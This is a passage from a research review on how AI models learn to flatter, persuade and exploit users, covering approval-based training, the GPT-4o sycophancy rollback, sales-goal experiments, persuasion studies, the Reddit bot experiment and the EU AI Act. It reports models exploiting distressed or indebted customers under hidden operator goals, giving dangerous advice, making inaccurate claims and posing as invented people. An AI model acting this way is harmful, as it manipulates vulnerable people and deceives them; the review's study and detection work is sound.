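Larger models developed smaller gaps in the therapy chats (a correlation of −0.84 between size and gap) but bigger gaps in the advice and political conversations (+0.81 and +0.72). The difference between therapy and advice is surprising because both involve someone tempted to do something harmful.

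The researchers traced the difference between the therapy and advice results to the prompts. In the therapy chats, the model was told that it was a therapy chatbot and given notes that explicitly identified which users were easily led. The advice prompts described only a helpful, friendly assistant, and easily led users could be recognized by writing that seemed to ask for permission. When the researchers told the advice models that they were therapists, larger models were no longer more harmful. When they also stated the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style, the pattern became similar to the one in the therapy chats. Larger models seem to be better both at heeding an explicit warning about a user and at noticing and exploiting a subtle hint.

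The title credits safety training, and this is well supported for the therapy conversations. Two models with about 7 billion weights that hadn't had safety training developed gaps about as large as those of the smallest chat models, while chat models with about 7 billion weights showed little or no exploitation. The evidence that safety training can make things worse is much weaker, because harm in the advice and political conversations increased with model size and general ability, and the researchers didn't test the effect of safety training separately.

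The training method may also explain why these models resisted better than Llama in the earlier experiments. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO with only five answers to each message, so it could reinforce only what a model already produced fairly often. The earlier KTO set-up picked the ten best-rated of 160 conversations, which could include one rare harmful answer. But a model that starts out well behaved isn't necessarily safe. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights showed no gap for the first half of training, but ended with a larger gap than the two smaller Qwen models.

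### What happened when companies trained on real approval

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

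The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, which each looked beneficial when tested alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. It also reports that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so in general. OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

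OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its tests of behaviour looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' opinion. It had therefore relied on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. It has since promised to treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a release, even when trials with users look good.

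OpenAI doesn't report that the update treated vulnerable people differently from others. The episode confirms that training on approval from real users can make a widely used assistant more flattering, but it doesn't show that the assistant will learn which users to flatter. If only 2% of users had received the worst answers, the company would probably have taken much longer than a weekend to notice.

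In a similar effort at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta AI would mark an answer with a heart (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, then tested the resulting models on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the ordinary one, and a version that gave them less weight received about 10% more.

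The strongest version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the milder one's by 4%. Both became more cheerful. The strongest version said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary version, apparently because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. Sometimes it repeated "bye" turn after turn to a user who was still typing. The reward model also tended to give lower scores to refusals, including appropriate ones, since few people reward an assistant for refusing.

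Users leave hearts on only about one message in a thousand, so a 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. So the reactions of a small and unusual group can shape an assistant that everyone uses. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people are also likely to reveal a lot about themselves. Han and colleagues didn't look at whether the model behaved differently with vulnerable users.

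### When the operator wants a sale

A business can turn a model against a customer without training it, by putting a sales goal in its instructions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested how 15 models respond to such instructions. They wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, in 12 areas including health, housing and travel. In one, an airline customer chooses between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher.

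The researchers first asked each model 20 times which option it would recommend when the operator had given it no goal. They kept a decision only if at least 80% of the clear answers agreed, and then made the other option the operator's goal. If a model recommends the refund every time but switches to the voucher after the airline asks it to, it has evidently changed its advice for the airline's sake.

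The customers came in matched pairs that differed by one sentence. For example, one customer said money was extremely tight, and the other said it was not an issue. Other pairs differed in anxiety, understanding of the subject, or having someone to talk to. The instructions had five levels: no goal, an open statement of the goal, the same goal with an order to hide it, a claim that the goal was approved company policy, and a promise of 100 points for each success. At the last level, the instructions also told the model to consider what the customer "believes, wants and fears".

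The table shows how often the models pushed the operator's option in any way, including by ordinary sales talk:

| Model | No goal | Open goal | Hidden goal | Company policy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open models together | 13.9% | 54.1% | 26.2% | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.2% | 66.9% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.0% | 31.3% | 10.0% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
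| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 7.9% | 88.0% | 49.4% | 89.0% | 82.9% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the only one of the 15 models that largely declined to push the operator's goal. Its being the most recent release doesn't explain this, since Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest Gemini model in the study, was among the most compliant. The operator's goal always went against the model's own recommendation, so the study didn't test whether GPT-6.1-sol would follow an operator's instruction to sell something it would have recommended anyway.

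### Which customers the models exploited

A reply counted as exploitative only if it used the customer's disclosure as a reason or as pressure to accept the option, decide immediately or stop asking others. Sympathy didn't count. Models can exploit a comfortable customer too, for instance by suggesting that someone with no money worries can easily afford the upgrade. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured how much more the goal increased exploitation for vulnerable customers than for their matched partners:

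targeting effect = (V with goal − V without) − (C with goal − C without)

V is the share of replies that exploit a vulnerable customer's disclosure, and C is the same share for the matched customer. If a goal raised V from 3% to 21% and C from 2% to 10%, for example, the effect would be 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points. For the nine open models, the measured effects in percentage points were:

| What the customer disclosed | Open goal | Hidden goal | Points |
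|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | +6.7 | +0.4 | +11.6 |
| Financial strain | +10.4 | +10.2 | +15.8 |
| Low knowledge | −3.4 | −0.7 | −8.4 |
| Nobody to ask | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 |

Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or financial strain in this way. When a customer who had hit her head felt unwell and anxious, Gemini-3.6-Flash gave her anxiety as a reason for her to sleep it off at home instead of going to hospital. When a waiter was short of money, another Gemini model called the last six days of his antibiotics "mostly just an expensive precaution".

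Customers who admitted to knowing little fared better than those who claimed to know a lot, and the reason is less obvious. Perhaps a claim to expertise gives the model something to flatter. The result is a reason not to assume that every apparent weakness attracts exploitation.

The effect of each vulnerability also depended on the operator's goal. When the operator wanted to sell something more expensive or close a sale faster, distress added 14.5 points. When it wanted customers to skip a protective step, such as a second opinion, distress added only 1.7 points and financial strain added 12.7. This makes sense, because anxious people want to get a decision over with, and people short of money want to avoid a cost. In each case, the models put more pressure on the customers who would find the operator's preferred option tempting.

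When told to hide the goal, the open models pushed half as much, and the effect of distress disappeared. The effect of financial strain hardly changed, probably because a pitch about money can look like a neutral comparison of costs.

With an open goal, GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers under financial strain less than comfortable ones, an effect of −6.7 points. In one case, an airline had told it to sell seat selection for $120, but it advised a customer short of money not to bother on a 90-minute flight. A model can evidently respond to a vulnerability by protecting the customer, whereas other models responded by exploiting it.

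### Detecting exploitation from the conversation

A consumer organisation or a website host can't usually read an operator's instructions, so Jiang and colleagues tested what it could learn from the conversation alone. They trained small language models as detectors on replies that the open models had written with an open goal.

Among replies that pushed the operator's option, the best detector told exploitation from ordinary salesmanship 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% of the time when it also had the customer's message, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose chatbots asked to judge the replies averaged at most 62%, so asking another assistant whether a sales pitch is manipulative is a weak safeguard. The detectors also worked on the GPT and Gemini models, even though they had not been trained on any examples from those models.

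These figures come from test sets with equal numbers of exploitative and acceptable replies. Exploitation is rarer in practice. It made up 9.1% of the open models' replies in pooled conversations with no goal or an open goal. On that mixture, a detector that screened every reply found 67% of the exploitative ones, and 65% of its alarms were correct. In 1,000 replies, 91 would be exploitative, and the detector would catch about 61 of them, miss about 30, and wrongly flag about 32 acceptable replies. That is accurate enough to select replies for a person to check, but not to punish a company automatically.

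The detectors worked less well for the people who most need protection. For the open models, the best detector missed 29% of exploitative replies to customers short of money, compared with 10% for customers who said that money was no issue. Kind and exploitative replies to somebody in difficulty both mention the difficulty, so they share many words. Detectors also performed worse on a type of vulnerability missing from their training, and real customers disclose far more than four types, including bereavement, illness and addiction.

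Showing that the operator was responsible is harder still, since models sometimes push an option without any instruction. Jiang and colleagues scored a detector by the chance that it ranks a push from a model with an operator's goal above a push from a model without one, so guessing would score 50%. The detector scored about 94% for goals that were not hidden. For hidden goals, it scored only 61% with open models and 53% with GPT and Gemini models. Two human annotators judged whether 50 pushes came from conversations with a hidden goal or with none, and got 56% and 66% right.

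Training on examples of hidden goals raised the score for the GPT and Gemini models to 84%, but the score was lower for methods of hiding a goal that the training had left out, so a careful operator could keep inventing new ones. Anyone enforcing a legal ban on exploiting vulnerability would therefore find it much easier to prove that a customer received an exploitative reply than that the business had asked for a sale. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals so that nobody would need to infer them.

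### How much simulated victims can prove

Williams and colleagues give two reasons for using simulated users. First, repeatedly deploying a model to real people while it learned to harm them would be expensive and possibly unethical. Second, they argue that the simulated users needn't resemble most people, because if even a small fraction of real users would reward harmful answers, a model can learn to find those users during training.

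This is a good argument, but it depends on those users existing, giving ratings and showing recognisable signs. Simulated users can't establish any of this, because the researchers told them what to like. Their ratings are also somewhat arbitrary. When Eshuijs and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the same answers as their original simulated users, the two ratings were within one point of each other on a ten-point scale only 12% of the time. Claude and the original simulated users agreed much better about which answers were harmful. So the models did learn harmful behaviour, but a different simulator might have rewarded it more or less.

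*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that such users exist. An automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming the user's belief that people were persecuting them. The researchers also looked for conversations in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions.

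In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up than average. Some people later regretted what they had done. A few had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and afterwards felt that the words weren't their own. Williams and colleagues assumed this pattern of approval at the time and harm later.

One in 300 is a sixth of the 2% in the experiment, and not every vulnerable person would reward a harmful answer. Williams and colleagues report little sign that targeting weakened as the share of vulnerable users fell, but they had given their model unusually clear signs of which users to target. A large assistant has so many conversations that one in 300 is still an enormous number. Sharma and colleagues' results don't show that training made Claude seek out vulnerable people. A user who arrives with a grand theory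 about themselves may prompt a bad answer and then approve of it, without the model having learned to target anyone.

The sales study has a different gap, because Jiang and colleagues measured what models wrote to a customer in a single reply, not whether the customer took the voucher. Akbulut and colleagues gave people in Britain, America and India decisions with real stakes in public policy, finance and health, and found that manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict their effect. So a 10-point rise in exploitative replies doesn't show that 10 more customers in every hundred were harmed, and is stronger evidence about the models' conduct.

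No published experiment has traced the whole sequence from real users' approval, through training, to an assistant that treats vulnerable people worse. A company could test much of it without putting anyone at risk. It could send Jiang and colleagues' matched messages to the versions of its assistant from before and after training on users' ratings, give neither version a sales goal, and check whether training widened the gap in how the assistant treats the anxious customer and the calm one. OpenAI and Meta both had such pairs of models in 2025.

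## Whether knowing the person makes AI more persuasive: four experiments

In Jiang and colleagues' sales tests, the models used customers' money worries to push a voucher, but the customers were invented, so nobody could accept or refuse it. Only experiments on people can show whether knowing someone makes a message more persuasive to them. Researchers were running such experiments well before ChatGPT. They call tailoring messages in this way microtargeting or, when it relies on personality, psychological targeting.

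### Facebook ads and Cambridge Analytica

Much of the early evidence comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook let advertisers choose people by the pages they had "liked", but not by personality. The researchers had a database of users' Likes and personality scores, so they knew, for example, that people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverts. For a British beauty retailer, they wrote some ads for introverted women and others for extraverted women, then showed both kinds to both groups.

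The ads reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. Ads that matched the audience's personality led to about 15 purchases per 100,000 people, and mismatched ads to about 10. That is an increase of 54%, but only about five extra purchases per 100,000 people. Matching made no difference to clicks. In a second experiment, with a crossword app, the benefit of matching was clear only among people who preferred the familiar to the new.

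These results may partly reflect how Facebook chose who saw each ad. According to *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024), advertising platforms decide which users see an ad partly based on its content. Facebook may have shown the introverted ad to the introverts most likely to buy after seeing it. An experimenter who compares two ads on such a platform can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who saw each ad.

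Cambridge Analytica made psychological targeting notorious. The academic Aleksandr Kogan built a quiz app that about 300,000 Facebook users installed. The app also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people in all. Kogan's company used the data to estimate personality traits and supplied information on about 30 million American voters to SCL, the group behind Cambridge Analytica.

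The British data protection regulator later seized the group's computers and tried to reconstruct what it had done. In its final letter to Parliament, ICO (2020), the regulator reported that the company mostly used standard, freely available software. The company's predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data hadn't been used to build the models, and some of its own staff doubted them. Its claim to hold 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans seems to have been exaggerated. The regulator found no role for the company in the Brexit referendum beyond some early work on the membership data of one party, UKIP. The investigation covered how the company handled data, not whether the ads changed anyone's vote.

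### Ads that ChatGPT wrote for one trait

In 2017, people still had to write the ads. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested whether ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 could write them instead. Across seven experiments with 1,788 participants, they gave the models one-line instructions, such as a request for an iPhone ad for someone "reserved and quiet". Other messages promoted trainers, a trip to Rome, exercise or action on climate change. Participants filled in questionnaires about their personality, motivation, moral values or politics.

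In most of the experiments, the researchers checked whether people preferred the message for their own personality type, for example whether extraverts preferred the ad aimed at extraverts. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. If matching did nothing, only one or two would be expected to be significant. Matching worked fairly consistently for extraversion and openness, but never for agreeableness.

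For the most realistic experiment, researchers brought back 297 people who had taken a personality test six to nine months earlier. ChatGPT wrote ads aimed at each person's most distinctive trait. A disorganised person, for example, might read that a weekend in Rome needs no schedule. People who saw the personalised ad first said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people who saw a general one first, on a scale that went up to $2,000. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both ads, the difference was $58. Personalising ads for a pair of trainers showed no clear benefit in either comparison.

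Nobody in these experiments bought anything. When participants saw only one version of an ad, they rated it as more persuasive if it matched them, but they weren't clearly willing to pay more. Most of the comparisons were between a matching message and one written for a different type of person, so the difference may come partly from the mismatched message putting people off. Only the experiment with returning participants tested whether a tailored ad beats a good ordinary one, which is what an advertiser wants to know.

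When the researchers described several of a person's traits to ChatGPT, it wrote a sentence for each in turn, so they went back to using one trait. Current models would probably handle this better.

Participants still preferred matching ads when the researchers told them that an AI model had written the ads for particular personalities. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found much the same with pop-up warnings on political ads. If tailoring works, telling people about it may not protect them.

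### Debating GPT-4 with six facts

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested arguments instead of ads. They had 900 Americans spend ten minutes debating a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant, with sides assigned at random. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

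When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who had no facts. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so they convert back like this:

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

If the probability starts at 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 1.812 and the probability rises to 64.4% (1.812 ÷ 2.812). If it starts at 20%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.453 and the probability rises to only 31%.

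This result combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of knowing facts about the participant, because the human opponents didn't have those facts. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were still 21.9% higher than the human opponents', though that could be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 shows that the facts themselves multiplied GPT-4's odds by 1.49. That would raise a probability of 50% to about 60%.

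The evidence for this smaller effect is weak. Its p-value was 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in 25 if the facts had no effect. Each version of GPT-4 debated only 150 people, and small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overstate its size. On the topics people felt most strongly about, even the personalised GPT-4 had no clear advantage over human opponents.

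It is also unclear what GPT-4 did with the facts. An analysis of the texts found no meaningful difference in its style with or without them. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it chose different arguments. Human opponents who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't, but they had only a few minutes to work out how to use them.

The debate format may matter too. Arguing for a position tends to make people more attached to it, and participants generally moved towards the side they had to defend, except when they faced the personalised GPT-4. Part of its success may therefore have come from preventing this effect, which may matter less in an ordinary chat, where users aren't assigned a side.

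### Nearly 77,000 people and a gain of less than half a point

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They first rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The model then tried to persuade them in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and they rated the position again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

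The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the person's initial rating and written explanation. The second was to train models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further facts, including age, education, party and how confident the person was in their view. The third was to train a reward model to predict which reply would change the person's mind most. At every turn, this model picked the best of at least 12 possible replies, with or without the personal information.

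On average, personalisation moved people by an extra 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the three methods added more than one point. Several other changes did much more:

| Change | Extra movement on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| A model trained with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
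| A reward model that picks persuasive replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Across the experiments, the 500 conversations that a statistical model identified as the most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Nearly 30% of the claims in those 500 conversations were inaccurate.

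When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. A model that makes many claims probably just gets more of them wrong. But nobody can check 25 claims during a nine-minute chat, so making many claims can easily persuade people more than it should, even without any information about them.

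The effects also lasted. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36–42% of the original change.

An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used written messages instead of conversations. GPT-4 wrote 200-word arguments based on a participant's true attributes, false attributes, or no attributes. Comparing true with false attributes is a good test of whether knowing the person matters, because GPT-4 is told to tailor the message in both cases. Overall, the targeted messages did no better than the best general message.

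The figure of 0.43 may somewhat understate how much knowing a person increases persuasion. Participants exchanged about seven messages with the model, so even a model that started with no information could learn a good deal about their views during the conversation. The experiments therefore compared models that had some knowledge of the person with models that had a little more.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

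The people who rated ChatGPT's ads, debated GPT-4 or talked to Hackenburg and colleagues' models knew that they were in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to test AI persuasion on people who didn't know, and chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and give an award to comments that change their mind. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that the team posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts from November 2024 to March 2025.

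For some replies, a language model first profiled the user from their earlier posts. According to the blog of HTC Vive, a headset maker, the system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post and another language model judged them in a knockout tournament. The team then posted the winner.

The accounts posted 1,783 comments. The personalised replies did best, earning awards 18% of the time, as The Decoder reported. General replies, written without a profile, earned them 17% of the time, according to the researchers' draft. If the experiment's three groups were roughly equal in size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of three or four points. The researchers also estimated in the draft that the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. This would put the human success rate at around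 3%.

The experiment was a serious breach of research ethics. The users hadn't agreed to take part, and the forum bans undisclosed AI accounts. The bots invented identities and personal histories to support their arguments. The researchers contacted the moderators only after collecting the data, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The moderators objected particularly to targeting people based on their posting histories.

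Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The university's ethics committee issued a formal warning. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the university first defended the study but later said it would investigate, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

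The evidence would be weak even without the breach. Users give awards publicly on a forum where they have asked for counterarguments, so an award may reflect politeness or good writing as well as a real change of mind. The human comments weren't a proper control group, because people write many of them quickly, while the system chose the best of 16 attempts and researchers reviewed each reply before posting it. Invented life stories may also explain much of the bots' success, since a reader may well defer to someone who claims to have lived through the problem, whether or not the story fits the reader's profile.

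The Reddit bots may have been very persuasive, but the user profiles apparently contributed little. On the second point, the results agree with those of Hackenburg and colleagues.

### Why the results differ

The experiments with the strictest comparisons found the smallest effects. Matz and colleagues mostly compared messages matched to the reader with messages meant for someone else. The headline result from the debates came from comparing GPT-4 with human opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the same kind of model with and without personal information, which is the best way to measure what the information adds.

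The kind of information also matters, because a persuader can learn very little about an individual from six demographic facts. With only demographics, Park and colleagues' agents had trouble beating a guess at the most common answer, but they did much better with an interview. An experiment that gives a persuader someone's age and party therefore reveals little about what the persuader could do with a two-hour interview about that person's life.

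This can't be the whole explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models each participant's own reasons for their view, which are among the most useful things a persuader can know, but the models became only slightly more persuasive.

Tailoring can also help only if people respond differently to the same message, and researchers disagree about how much they do. If one argument worked best on everyone, even perfect knowledge of each person would add nothing. Suppose instead that one argument moves half the population by 12 points and the other half by 6, and a second argument does the reverse. Giving everyone the same argument would move people by 9 points on average. A persuader that always knew which half a person belonged to could move everyone by 12. If it guessed right 60% of the time, the average would be 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 6 = 9.6, only 0.6 points more than without tailoring.

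A gain of 0.43 could therefore mean that people are much alike in what persuades them, or that the models had too little information to tell them apart. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Better user models won't make AI much more persuasive if people are alike, but if the models had too little information, a personal assistant with years of memories could be much more persuasive than anything in these experiments.

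One result supports the first explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested psychological strategies, including moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's core values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Adapting to a person takes up time that the model could spend giving reasons.

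### From opinions to actions

All four experiments measured ratings, opinions or awards, but a fraudster or a campaign usually wants people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The participants were 14,779 British adults. After talking to a model for about seven minutes, they could sign on a separate website with their name and e-mail address. The researchers told the models to hide that they were trying to persuade, and informed participants afterwards.

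The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also led people to give slightly more to the organisations behind the petitions. But the methods that changed opinions most didn't get the most signatures. In the second experiment, facts about the issue were among the best ways to increase support for a petition, yet they had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. A model that could mix several strategies, such as asking for small commitments or helping people plan exactly when to act, raised signing by 23.7 points.

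The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing a petition was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, given these results, we can't assume that personalisation adds as little to actions as it does to opinions. The petition experiments didn't test personalisation, and the researchers say it should be among the comparisons repeated with real behaviour.

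Their exploratory results suggest that a user model could also help a campaign decide whom to approach. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A campaign that wants signatures would therefore benefit from knowing who already supports the petition, even if it gave everyone the same speech. Since simulations of people predict opinions best, choosing whom to approach is a more immediate use of a user model than tailoring the speech to each person.

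The eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle may be getting people to talk to a persuasive AI model at all, since they had to pay participants to do so. A personal assistant doesn't have this problem, because its users already talk to it, often every day.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI models changed attitudes by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did, and were also better at getting people to give real money to charity. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that language models outperformed humans in donation appeals across different levels of personalisation, so their advantage probably doesn't depend on knowing the donor.

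*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect their donations. So a person may warm to an assistant that seems to understand them without donating more.

Of the experiments described here, only the 2017 Facebook ads study tested whether tailoring affects real purchases, and its results are hard to interpret because Facebook chose who saw the ads.

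### Months of acquaintance

A persuader has little chance to use what it knows about a person in a single conversation. Over several months, an assistant could learn which arguments the person has already rejected, wait until they are tired or upset, and shift their views a little at a time. The closest test so far is Akbulut and colleagues' five-day experiment on relationship advice, but their chatbots were trying to help, so it can't show what a persuader with the same memory would achieve.

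A test of long-term influence would need three groups: one that talks to an AI persuader that remembers earlier conversations, one that talks to the same persuader without its memory, and one that has ordinary conversations. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether the memory or the repetition had influenced people. The experiment would be expensive but not particularly difficult, and the persuader could encourage something as harmless as taking the stairs.

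### Knowledge of weaknesses

None of these experiments gave the persuader the information a manipulator would most want, such as what someone fears, whom they can't refuse, or how they behave when lonely. The personality trait closest to this is neuroticism, which Park and colleagues' agents predicted better than the other four traits. Matz and colleagues left it out of nearly all their 2024 tests because a reassuring message appeals to anxious and calm people alike, which makes it hard to write contrasting messages for the two groups. The Facebook ads in their 2017 paper used only extraversion and openness, although the paper warns that someone could aim casino ads at people prone to gambling.

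A small average effect could also hide a large effect on the people most at risk. If knowing a person's weaknesses moved 2% of people by an extra 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Their result rules out a large effect on most people, but not on a few. To test for such an effect, researchers would need to measure vulnerability before the conversation and compare how much personalisation affects vulnerable participants and others. They would also need a very large sample, since 2% of 1,000 participants is only 20 people.

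An experiment that tells an AI model about people's debts and then has it sell them something would harm them if it worked, which is a good reason why nobody has run one. But researchers could test the same kind of knowledge on something that participants want. They could ask smokers who are trying to quit why their earlier attempts failed, then give the answers to the AI assistants of a randomly chosen half. If the informed assistants helped many more people to quit than the others did, that would show that knowing someone's weak points gives an AI model substantial influence over what they do. The result would be weaker evidence about fraud, because a smoker who wants to quit cooperates with the assistant, while the target of a fraud would resist if they understood what was happening.

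## Rules and safeguards against manipulative use: the EU AI Act, company policies and design proposals

Lawmakers and AI companies have written rules on manipulation without knowing how much a detailed user model adds to the risk. The strictest rules are in the European Union's AI Act. Article 5 lists practices that are illegal throughout the EU, starting with harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people.

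### What Article 5 bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

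The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how it interprets each of these terms. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

Suppose a lender offers a free budgeting assistant. A man asks it to help him write to his landlord about late rent, and he often messages it at three in the morning. The assistant infers that he is anxious about debt. The lender has instructed it to promote a €3,000 loan at 3.25% a month, which would cost him about €1,370 in interest over two years. The assistant tells him that he could finally sleep tonight if he accepted, and falsely adds that the offer ends at midnight.

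An authority that wanted to use Article 5 against this assistant would have to prove the following:

| | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploiting vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Use of a weakness that comes from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on the decision | It appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision, so that he borrowed when he otherwise wouldn't have | It materially distorted his behaviour |
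| Harm | Significant, and either actual or reasonably likely | The same |
| Intent to harm | Not required | Not required |

### Proving the technique and its effect

The false deadline is the easiest part of the case because it is plainly deceptive. Without it, the authority would have to rely on the remark about sleep. That remark could also count as manipulative, since the Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data or vulnerabilities.

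A system can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate people during training because their feedback rewards it. This happened in Williams and colleagues' experiments, where simulated users gave the feedback. A company has a defence if the manipulative behaviour was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

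It is probably harder to prove that the man would not have borrowed without the sales pitch. Nobody can observe that directly, but the lender may have compared different pitches on its customers. Suppose 4% of customers in his position accept a plain offer and 7% accept the tailored one. If the tailored pitch put nobody off, three in every seven people who accepted it would have refused the plain offer. The figures can't show whether this man was one of them.

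That may well be enough for Article 5, which requires only a plausible causal link. The Commission thinks authorities should normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, by analogy with consumer law. They can consider the particular person instead when manipulation is highly personalised. This exception makes sense because a pitch written for one anxious man might not affect the average customer.

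A lender's assistant could also avoid false statements and send the man accurate stories about evictions every evening until he thinks he is about to lose his home. This is over-persuasion, and Article 5 doesn't clearly permit or forbid it. The Commission cites a consumer-law ruling that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. But it also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

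### Which vulnerabilities count

In its guidelines, the Commission accepts that over-indebtedness, even if temporary, can be a specific economic situation. Worrying about money is not enough, so Article 5(1)(b) probably doesn't protect someone with a good salary and one late payment, however anxious they are. The Commission also excludes loneliness and grievances from this ban because anyone can experience them.

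Article 5(1)(b) fits badly with the evidence on which weaknesses AI models exploit. Jiang and colleagues found that sales goals led many models to exploit customers' distress as well as their money worries. Only severe financial trouble would clearly count under Article 5(1)(b). Distress alone would have to come under Article 5(1)(a), so the authority would also have to show that the pitch appreciably impaired the customer's judgement.

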